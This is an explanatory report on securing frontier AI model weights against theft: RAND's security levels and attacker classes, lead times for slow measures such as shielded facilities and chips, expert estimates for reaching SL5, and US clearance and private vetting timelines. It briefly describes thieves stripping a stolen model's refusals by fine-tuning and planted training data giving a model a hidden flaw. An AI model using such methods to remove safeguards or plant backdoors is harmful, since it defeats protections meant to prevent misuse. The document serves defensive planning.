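# How Long AI Security Upgrades Take, and How to Schedule Them Ahead of AI Capability

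## Model weights, security levels and lead time

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs its tasks well. The final numbers, called the model's weights, encode what it has learned. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model, so much of AI security consists of protecting those files from theft. Some protections take a day to switch on. Others, such as special buildings, vetted staff and redesigned chips, take months or years, and before they are ready, a model may become valuable enough to justify a major state's best efforts to steal it.

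### Why theft cannot be undone

Training a large AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, estimated that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of the training, data and research, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might infer it from them.

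A developer that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it, block accounts, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but none of these protections hold once the model is stolen. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's lead author explains that monitoring stops mattering once the thief runs the model independently. The thief can also remove trained-in refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

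Rodriguez asked Nevo how much the theft of a model matters if the next generation will soon overtake it. Nevo thought it depended on what the thief wanted. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value over time, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. For misuse, which was Nevo's main worry, the theft still matters because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one. This also affects scheduling, because protection that arrives late does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen.

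The size of model weights gives the defender one advantage. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, such as an idea for a better training method, which someone can reveal in a single phone call.

### Attacker classes and security levels

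RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand that class. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. The table gives the size of the operation in each class, from RAND's definitions (reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues), and one protection RAND lists for each level.

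| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | One typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, a further proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
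| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights |
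| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Weights on a network with no connection to the outside world |

RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because it thought the two were about equally costly to defend against. Nevo explained why insiders matter so much with an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and the developer is 98% sure of each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. SL3 therefore reduces the number of people with access and limits those who keep it to a narrow interface.

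The SL4 cap relies on the weights being a large file. With illustrative figures of two terabytes of weights and a hardware limit of one megabyte per second on outgoing data, a thief would need 23 days of uninterrupted copying, while ordinary text replies are small enough to pass freely. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and bound to severely harm legitimate use.

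The classes describe operations, not countries. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how much a state wants its model, which depends largely on what the model can do.

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations it faces. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Developers'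 security levels are not public. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps the most advanced starting on SL4 and some labs well below that.

Attackers have also changed since RAND drew up the classes. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities available to far more people, including non-experts, than the language models of 2025 did. A budget of $1,000 probably pays for a more capable attack than it did in 2024, so the lower security levels may now stop fewer of the attackers they were designed to stop.

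### Capability thresholds

Not every model needs SL5. If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it gains nothing by guarding its own copy. Developers need a rule for deciding how much protection each model needs, and several have published one, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". RAND described these policies in 2024 as matching levels of dangerous ability to protections that the developer commits to put in place. A capability threshold is the point at which a stronger protection is required. The policies cover more than security, but security is a critical part of them, and they often define a level of protection by the attackers it must keep out. For example, a hypothetical policy could require a developer to be able to keep a model's weights from criminal groups and insiders once the model can give a novice real help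 with a biological weapon, and from states once it can do the work of an AI research team.

That last threshold is the one that most worries people who work on SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that includes security engineers from frontier labs. It defines "covered models" as models past the thresholds that their developer has designated as requiring SL5. Its primary case is a lab approaching fully automated AI research. A model that can speed up the development of its successors has enormous economic and military value, so rival states have strong reasons to steal it or to stop others from having it.

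A threshold rule sets the deadline for a protection by tying it to an event in the model's development, but it doesn't set when the work must begin. This hardly matters for a protection that takes a day, but if the protection takes two years, the developer has to begin two years before the event, based on a forecast of when the event will happen.

### Lead time and exposure

The lead time of a protection is the calendar time from deciding on it to having it in working use. Suppose a lab's policy requires a shielded room for any model above a certain threshold. The room's walls block the radio signals that computers emit, so an eavesdropper outside can't pick them up. If the lab orders the room on the day tests show that its newest model has crossed the threshold, and the room opens two years later, the lead time is two years. The lab's exposure, meaning the time a model spends above a threshold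 before the protection meant for it is finished, is also two years.

If the lab had ordered the room eighteen months before the crossing, the exposure would have been six months. An order two years ahead would have brought it to zero. An order three years ahead would have left the room standing ready for a year, which costs money but costs nothing in security. As a formula:

exposure = order date + lead time − date of crossing (or zero, if the result is negative)

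The lab chooses the order date and can sometimes shorten the lead time. It can only forecast the date of crossing.

An exposed model usually has some protection. The lab in the example may already have strong passwords, a short access list and guards at the door. But RAND stressed that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. Better passwords do not protect against an antenna in the building opposite, so the model stays exposed until the lab closes that particular gap.

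The shielded room is a long-lead item, a protection that a developer must order or begin years before it is needed and cannot speed up much by spending more. Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first version of their standard entirely to such items, and gave facility construction, hardware procurement and organisational capability as examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add staff screening and supplier checks. AI chips are the clearest example, because a developer that wants new security features in a chip has to approach the manufacturer while the architecture is still open and cannot influence the design afterwards.

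A quick win is a protection that a developer can have in use on its existing systems within weeks or a few months. Examples are requiring multifactor authentication, deleting copies of the weights from laptops, and removing people from the access list. RAND observed that a developer at SL1 can readily improve its security through stricter settings and policies.

The time a security measure takes does not always rise with its level. SL5 requires that nobody enter the weight storage area unsupervised, and an organisation with enough trusted people could introduce that rule fairly fast. Lower levels can include slow measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about research know-how, advise organisations that may need even level 3 within several years to consider preparing their buildings, staff screening and supplier checks in advance.

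RAND generally advised putting one level properly in place before investing in the next, since costs rise steeply. It made an exception for a developer that must climb several levels within a few years. Such a developer may need to identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start on them in parallel. The SL5 Task Force has built its plan on this exception. Its goal is SL5 optionality, which means having the slow parts of SL5 ready so that a developer can switch on the full level quickly if needed. Thiergart and colleagues put the time to switch on at six months or less, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts it at three to six months. The developer builds, vets and procures beforehand, so only those last months of lead time remain when the threshold comes near.

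### Calendar time and effort

Effort is the amount of work a task takes, counted in days of labour. Calendar time is how long the task takes to finish. For some tasks, spending money on more workers shortens the calendar time. Suppose a lab must review 400 internal programs and each takes an engineer one day. One engineer would need 400 working days, more than a year and a half, while twenty engineers would need four weeks.

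Other tasks consist mostly of waiting. A background check may take only a few days of work but spend months in an agency's queue. The lab cannot shorten the queue by hiring more recruiters, but it can submit a hundred names at once and get results for all of them in about the time one would take. Construction falls between the two. A builder can add shifts, but the inspector cannot approve a room until it is finished. Any task that passes through an outside body, such as a government office or a chip manufacturer, runs at least partly on that body's timetable.

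A developer's security budget is a poor guide to how long its security upgrades will take, because even a very rich developer, which can pay to speed up reviews, must still wait for an inspector.

### The question and the evidence for it

To have protection working when a capable model arrives, a developer needs to know how long each upgrade takes, how reliable that estimate is, and how early to begin. The margin looks thin. The SL5 Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced it expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the task force, thinks that, on the default path, models will probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before SL5 exists.

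Several kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- Security specialists have given estimates, as in a proposal from the US think tank IFP for a federal effort over two to three years to make SL5 possible.
- Government agencies keep administrative records of how long they take to clear people and to accredit secure buildings.
- Chip design and manufacture follow an engineering cycle, which limits how soon a new security feature can reach a data centre.
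- Case histories exist for organisations that overhauled their security under pressure, including the US nuclear weapons laboratories after 1998, Google after 2010 and Microsoft after 2023.
- Audits of US defence contractors test whether firms that claimed to have a protection really had it.
- AI developers have published schedules of their own, which anyone can compare with what they went on to deliver.

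## Expert estimates of how long top-tier security takes

Security specialists have published several estimates of how long SL5 would take, ranging from two to five years. The estimates measure different things and come from an overlapping group of people, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### RAND's five years

The longest estimate, five years, comes from RAND (2024), which wrote that developing, implementing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave the figure as an example, without a range, and it covers everything from research to working use. RAND also thought it unclear whether anyone would do this work unprompted. In the press, articles such as SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* reported that the necessary measures could take five years to implement. A summary of *AI companies are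 not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, also gives five years. The summary follows RAND's scale of security levels, so this is probably RAND's figure again and not a second estimate.

RAND's examples of slow work are physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, fully isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights. This hardware would resemble the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use to sign messages without revealing the secret key.

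RAND listed eight urgent measures and thought most of them feasible within about a year if developers made them a priority. It advised developers to write a security plan aimed at weight theft, gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the software through which staff use the weights. It also advised them to run a programme against insider threats, build several layers of defence, and hire outside teams to simulate attacks by a serious adversary. RAND considered the eighth measure, confidential computing, harder than the rest. It uses hardware to keep the weights encrypted or isolated from the host machine during processing.

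Thiergart's guess that most frontier labs were only moving into SL3 provides a rough check on RAND's one-year estimate. The guess dates from about a year after RAND's report came out, and at least five of the eight measures belong to SL3. If the guess was right, most labs did not do in a year what RAND thought they could. This doesn't refute RAND's estimate, which assumed that developers would give the work priority, but it suggests that they often don't.

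### How RAND arrived at its numbers

RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion gives the number as 31). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts at such companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Six were government security specialists, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half therefore had direct experience of the organisations whose security they discussed.

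RAND asked these experts mainly about attacks. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and had experts score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each one against an average tech company with SL1 defences. It then showed them the draft scores, took corrections, and held in-person workshops where they could argue with each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the answers varied too much for a true average, so each published score is a judgement of where opinion centred.

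The scores helped RAND decide which defences belong at which level. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks follow this pattern, out of reach for the lower three classes but feasible for a state.

RAND's methods chapter describes no similar procedure for durations, such as scoring how long an isolated network takes to build or comparing answers in a workshop. The five-year figure looks like an informed remark by people who had just spent many hours with experts, so it deserves some weight, but it has less support than the attack scores.

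### Nevo's two-to-three-year sprint

In 2025, the lead author of RAND's report proposed a shorter period. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the think tank IFP, called for a US government effort over two to three years, led from the White House. It has five parts:

- **Software:** The National Security Agency (NSA) would help labs audit their code, and the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended.
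- **Hardware:** Agencies would share protections against tampering that the government has sometimes kept to itself, pay for research on secure components, and trace where AI hardware and software come from.
- **Personnel:** Agencies would design screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, which may require exceptions to employment law.
- **Facilities:** The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would build small pilot sites and then full-scale secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
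- **Integrated operations:** The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them, and intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats.

Nevo argued that companies won't reach top-tier security on their own because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that don't. His estimate of two to three years therefore depends on a government programme. RAND estimated five years but questioned whether anyone would start.

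The estimates also have different end points. Nevo's sprint aims at SL5 optionality, and he attached no dates to its stages. His hardware research should reach at least "Technology Readiness Level 5", about halfway up a nine-step scale that ends with systems proven in use. His pilot sites could run finished models but not do the main training of new ones, and they would also serve as emergency shelters for models found after training to need protection. A successful sprint could therefore finish in three years with tested components and a few pilot sites, and with most of the construction still to come. On that reading, Nevo's estimate and RAND's are compatible.

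### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed of these documents is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, published in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, which produced it, started in March 2025 and had about 40 members that May. By the time of the draft, a core team led a technical group of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators, and there was a second group of industry security leaders. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former NSA cybersecurity director, and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

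Despite its title, the document is a preliminary draft from a non-profit group that cannot enforce it. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. Because it covers only long-lead items, it leaves out most of the ordinary controls that a high-security site also needs, and a lab that did everything in version 0.1 would still be some way from SL5.

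Its central idea is a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in inner enclaves, each confined to one building, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if the other protections fail. The paper also recommends buildings modelled on US facilities for secret intelligence, chips that protect the weights from the host computer, five tiers of staff vetting, and checks on suppliers and incoming data.

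In May 2025, Thiergart described the aim as giving US labs the option "within the coming three years", ideally sooner, which meant by May 2028. The draft's target of 2028 or 2029 extends as much as a year and a half past that, though the difference may only reflect looser wording.

The target also falls at about the time when, according to the draft, labs will need the protection, so it isn't an estimate of how long the work will take. It suggests that some well-placed people consider 2028 or 2029 worth attempting. They may not consider it likely, because the Institute for Security and Technology expects automated AI research to arrive before the protection does on the default path.

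| Source | Date | Figure | What should exist by the end | Implied finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | "e.g., five years" | Measures against the most capable states, in use | About 2029 |
| Nevo | 2025 | Two to three years | Tools that allow a quick move to SL5 | 2027 to 2028 |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Within three years | The option of SL5 for US labs | By May 2028 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch on | The option of SL5, then SL5 itself | Mid-2030 at the latest |

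The last finish date assumes that a lab decides to switch on at the end of 2029.

### Open questions that could move the date

Thiergart and colleagues highlight three uncertainties, and each could upset the schedule.

The authors don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out spies sent by a major state. If they can't, developers will need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law, and the timetable will depend partly on Congress and federal agencies.

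They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in the data entering an AI lab, such as training text planted to give a model a hidden flaw. They write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule.

It is still unclear whether layered encryption can protect long-distance links from a major state. If it can't, labs will have to move large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, and a lab that had spread its data centres across the country would have to rethink where to build.

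The question about hostile data also shows that "SL5" covers more than it did in 2024. RAND considered only the theft of weights and left measures that need novel research out of its SL5 benchmark. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research secrets and guard against sabotage. Their SL5 is a larger project than the one RAND thought might take five years, but their target date is about the same.

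### Reasons for doubt about the estimates

The documents are far from independent. Nevo led RAND's report, wrote the sprint proposal and co-wrote the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which adapted the five levels to research know-how. He now directs a RAND centre whose purpose includes shaping policy, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 report, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to its *Securing AI Model Weights*. The standard's acknowledgements include two of his Irregular colleagues. Three of the 18 experts whom RAND thanked by name are also on the standard's provisional list of 19.

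The groups of experts behind these estimates likely overlap, since few people know both how states steal secrets and how AI labs work. A planner should therefore count the four figures in the table as closer to one or two independent opinions.

Most of these people also want the work to happen, and some sell security services. That could lead them to overestimate, because a longer lead time strengthens the case for starting now, or to underestimate, because a shorter one makes the project look like a better use of money. An estimate of two to five years is long enough to support the first argument and short enough to support the second, which is a reason for some caution, though I wouldn't call it evidence of bias.

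A more basic difficulty is that nobody has finished an SL5 site. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Experts know how long some of the parts take, because people have built secure rooms and designed chips before, but they have no record of how long it takes to make all the parts work together in a lab that is still training models.

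Estimates for the individual areas can also make the whole upgrade look easier than it is. If each of Nevo's five areas had an independent 80% chance of being ready within three years, the chance that all five would be ready by then would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. If delays shared a cause, such as a late budget, the chance would be higher, but no more than 80%.

### Whether SL5 is achievable at all

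Past breaches lend some support to the RAND interviewees who doubted that any system could hinder an OC5 operation. Organisations that spent heavily on security, including US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, have suffered severe breaches. RAND expects capable states to have methods that defenders have never seen, and many of its national security interviewees said that most such attacks never become public.

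The case for SL5 depends on limiting what an intruder can do once inside. RAND's benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4, and the cap on outgoing data is meant to keep working when the other layers fail. Opponents can reply that some large transfers must still go out on physical media, which gives insiders a route, and that a cap tight enough to work may be too tight for researchers. RAND's interviewees disagreed on this point. They also agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security, so a lab in a hurry can't easily tell which slow measures it could safely skip.

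It is also hard to tell when a site has reached SL5. Most sophisticated intruders remain undetected for years, so a first year without a detected breach is weak evidence that a new site is secure. RAND's definition of SL5 doesn't specify a probability of success or a period over which to measure it. A more precise definition might require that attacks of the kind SL5 is meant to stop fail nine times in ten over two years, but even then it's hard to see how anyone outside a major intelligence agency could test whether a site meets it.

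These disagreements affect the lead time. For interviewees who believed SL3 would stop any attacker, top-tier security might be a year or two away for a determined lab. For those who believed SL5 is both necessary and possible, the end of the decade is a reasonable guess. Those who believed no security level would stop every attacker have no finish date to plan for, but they could still want to start the slow measures early, because a theft that takes three years instead of one may yield only an outdated model.

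## Vetting, clearances and security hiring

Experts could only estimate how long a whole SL5 programme would take, but there is data on one part of it, checking whether people are trustworthy. US agencies carry out hundreds of thousands of background investigations a year for security clearances and report how long they take. A security clearance is a government decision, after such an investigation, that a person may see classified information. A company's employee currently waits about eight months for a first clearance at Top Secret, the highest of the three levels. Most staff at AI labs cannot get one, so labs would have to vet them privately, and there is no comparable data on how long private vetting takes.

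### The steps of a Top Secret clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own initiative. For a company's employee, the process runs as follows:

1. The employer obtains a facility clearance, which allows a company to handle classified information. As National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains, a company cannot nominate itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for a specific contract. The company then files papers on its ownership, foreign interests and key managers with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also examines any parent companies.
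2. The employee gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record.
3. Investigators check records and interview the employee and people who know them. DCSA does about 95% of the government's investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.
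4. An official called an adjudicator weighs the findings and decides whether the employee is eligible.
5. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and may then see the classified material that the job requires. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance, a practice called continuous vetting.

DCSA aims to finish vetting for the company's own clearance within 14 days of receiving the papers in 90% of cases. This target leaves out the time a company spends finding a sponsor.

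### Processing times and what the averages hide

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances. Initiation took 20 days and the investigation 97. Adjudication then took 126, more than half of the total. An employer can do little to shorten adjudication, but it can avoid mistakes on the form, since a rejected case takes 12.5 days on average to resolve.

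Other official figures look much shorter. Most come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The 227-day figure comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

| What the figure covers | Period | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' Top Secret clearances, all cases | April to June 2026 | 243 |
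| Contractors' Top Secret clearances, fastest 90% | October to December 2025 | 227 |
| High-risk posts across the government (including Top Secret), fastest 90% | January to March 2026 | 148 |
| DCSA investigations for high-risk posts, without the other steps, all cases | April to June 2026 | 82 |
| The same investigations, fastest 90% | April to June 2026 | 67 |

The government-wide average includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so it is a poor guide for contractors. An AI lab should use the 243-day figure for planning.

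The last two rows show how much the "fastest 90%" convention hides. Congress introduced it in 2004, and the council began to report all cases only in 2026. If the fastest 90% of investigations average 67 days and all of them average 82, the slowest tenth must average about 217 days:

(82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1 = 217

If a lab needs ten people with clearances before it can open a secure site, and their cases are independent, the chance that at least one falls into the slowest tenth of clearance cases is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

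In another respect, the averages overstate the wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting start their jobs before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. They start on a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, which took 24 days on average for high-risk posts. Interim access helps fill vacancies but is less useful against spies, because someone prepared by a foreign intelligence service will probably have a clean form and no criminal record. The full investigation is the step with some chance of catching them, so a lab that wants to know when its vetting will protect the weights should count to the final decision.

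The data are also weak. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 39% inaccurate and 24% incomplete. Of the figures on timeliness, 86% were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. This was mostly because agencies used a calculation method that didn't follow official guidance. As a result, much of what the government reported from 2020 to 2024 made clearances look faster than they were. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards.

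### The backlog of 2018

Clearance times depend on the length of the queue, which has varied widely. GAO found that pending investigations grew from 190,000 in August 2014 to more than 709,000 in September 2017, and that the bureau then in charge had no plan for reducing them. The queue peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to the Office of Personnel Management's press release *NBIB Significantly Reduces Background Investigation Inventory* (2019). Some contractors reported waiting 534 days for their employees' clearances, according to Defense One (2020).

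The government took a little under two years to recover, partly by hiring more staff and automating some of the work. By early 2020, the queue was down to around 200,000, which DCSA regarded as a normal workload. The average Top Secret investigation then took 79 days, down from a high of 411, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *DCSA Reports Improvements in Security Clearance Processing*.

The queue has since grown and shrunk again. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) puts it at just over 290,000 in September 2024 and about 100,000 in January 2026. By the spring quarter it was rising, though the council's two reports for that quarter give different totals, 121,000 and over 152,000. Both attribute the rise to higher demand and the growing number of alerts from continuous vetting, which investigators have to follow up.

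A lab that applies for clearances today might reasonably expect to wait eight months, but if another backlog builds up, its employees could wait a year and a half. Labs would be unlikely to cause one. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, so 5,000 applications from AI labs would add only about 3.5%.

### Trusted Workforce 2.0 and its late computer system

In March 2018, a month before the peak, the council began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. It reduces five levels of investigation to three, replaces reinvestigation roughly every five years with continuous vetting, automates the simpler decisions, and should let workers change employers without starting again. The reform is partly in place. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Its investigations for high-risk posts, counting the fastest 90%, took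 67 days that spring, down from 157 the previous summer. The whole process still takes about twice the council's 75-day target for such posts, and the council has moved the end of the reform from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028.

Much of the delay comes from a computer system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which is supposed to support vetting for most federal agencies and more than 13,000 companies and other organisations. According to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, the Department of Defense began work on NBIS in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones, and DCSA paused the project in early 2024 to rethink it. By then, the department had spent nearly $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems it was meant to replace. The department now expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031 and to complete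 development in fiscal 2027. If that date holds, a project planned to take three years will have taken about eleven.

GAO doubts that it will. The new cost estimate passed GAO's tests, but the schedule did not, because the programme had no valid critical path (the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets a project's earliest finish date) and had never analysed the risks to its dates. Programme officials replied that they build the software in short cycles and that defining a critical path would misrepresent and constrain the work. Czyz countered that a valid critical path gives managers reliable estimates and helps them find problems. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the council pushed back at least 46% of the milestones that depend on NBIS, which supports GAO's view. Investigations still got faster while NBIS was unfinished, which suggests that a shorter queue mattered more than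 new software.

DCSA also hopes to speed up vetting with AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI for many small decisions that then go to a human. Contractors' employees waited 243 days on average in the quarter when the article appeared (June 2026), so a cut from months to hours can't yet apply to the whole process.

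### Why most AI lab staff cannot get clearances

The first obstacle to getting clearances is sponsorship. A sponsor has to show that a company needs classified information for a specific contract, and a lab's model weights aren't classified. An engineer who trains commercial models therefore can't get a clearance for that work, even if a foreign state wants the models. A lab with a classified defence contract can obtain clearances for staff on that contract, but this leaves out most of the staff who can access the weights.

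The executive order that governs security clearances limits them to US citizens, apart from narrow exceptions that stop at the Secret level. Many researchers at US labs are foreign nationals. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and a lab can't shorten the wait by spending more. If a lab required clearances for access to its model weights, it would have to move some of its best researchers to other work.

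A lab can run its own background checks instead, but the law limits what it may ask and do:

- Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs a person's written permission before it buys a background report on them.
- Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not give applicants lie detector tests. The government uses these for some of its most sensitive posts, and they led to long disputes at the nuclear weapons laboratories.
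- Under civil rights and immigration law, employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, so a lab can't simply refuse everyone born in a rival country. The law makes some exceptions for jobs in which a statute or a government contract imposes security or citizenship requirements, which most lab jobs lack.

Private employers also can't search intelligence files. That may be the most important limit, because a foreign service that places someone in a lab will try to leave nothing suspicious in the records that employers can check.

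### Nuclear power plants as a precedent

Congress has already dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Most plants belong to companies, and most of their workers don't need access to state secrets, but one malicious worker could do great harm. The Atomic Energy Act therefore requires plant operators to fingerprint people before giving them unescorted access and to have the FBI check their criminal history. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules add checks of identity, employment, credit and character, a psychological assessment, and training for staff to notice worrying behaviour in colleagues. Nevo cited the commission as a precedent for changing employment law so that AI companies can screen staff with access to sensitive systems.

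The nuclear precedent fits AI labs well in two ways. Plant operators must verify foreign nationals' identity and immigration status, but they don't have to require citizenship. The rules also apply to every operator, so a company doesn't lose recruits to a competitor that vets less thoroughly.

The scheme is less suited to stopping spies, because its checks look for criminals, unstable people and would-be saboteurs and would probably miss a patient agent with a good cover story. A lab also can't adopt it alone, since the FBI check depends on a statute. Congress would have to pass one and an agency would have to write the rules, and a lab can't predict how long either step would take well enough to plan around it.

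### The private substitute in the SL5 Standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to bring a private company's vetting as close as possible to the government's. A lab would assign every post to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Staff at every level would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, which the lab would check against sources a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the lab would also interview the person and their references.

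From SenL-3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they also accept restrictions that last after they leave. The lab would rescreen all staff at intervals that shorten from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, and would monitor them in between. This rescreening would be far more frequent than the government's old reinvestigations, but it would rely on weaker sources.

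The draft adds two-person rules partly because, as Thiergart and colleagues admit, private vetting may not be enough to keep out a major state's spies. Two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve critical operations on the weights, and two must always be present in the shielded areas where the protected network runs.

In Nevo's example, 50 employees have access and the chance of a leak is 64%. If such rules meant that a theft needed two disloyal people, the chance that the group contained at least two would be about 26%. Cutting the group to ten would reduce it to under 2%. These figures assume that each person's disloyalty is independent of the others'. A state can recruit or place people in pairs, so the real benefit against an OC5 operation is smaller.

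The draft makes it hard to keep the list short, however. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the shielded areas unescorted, and every terminal on the protected network has to be inside one of those areas. Read literally, this means that each researcher who uses the network needs either the highest level of vetting or a constant escort. A lab with several hundred such researchers would have to vet them all as custodians, hire many escorts, or move much of its research off the network.

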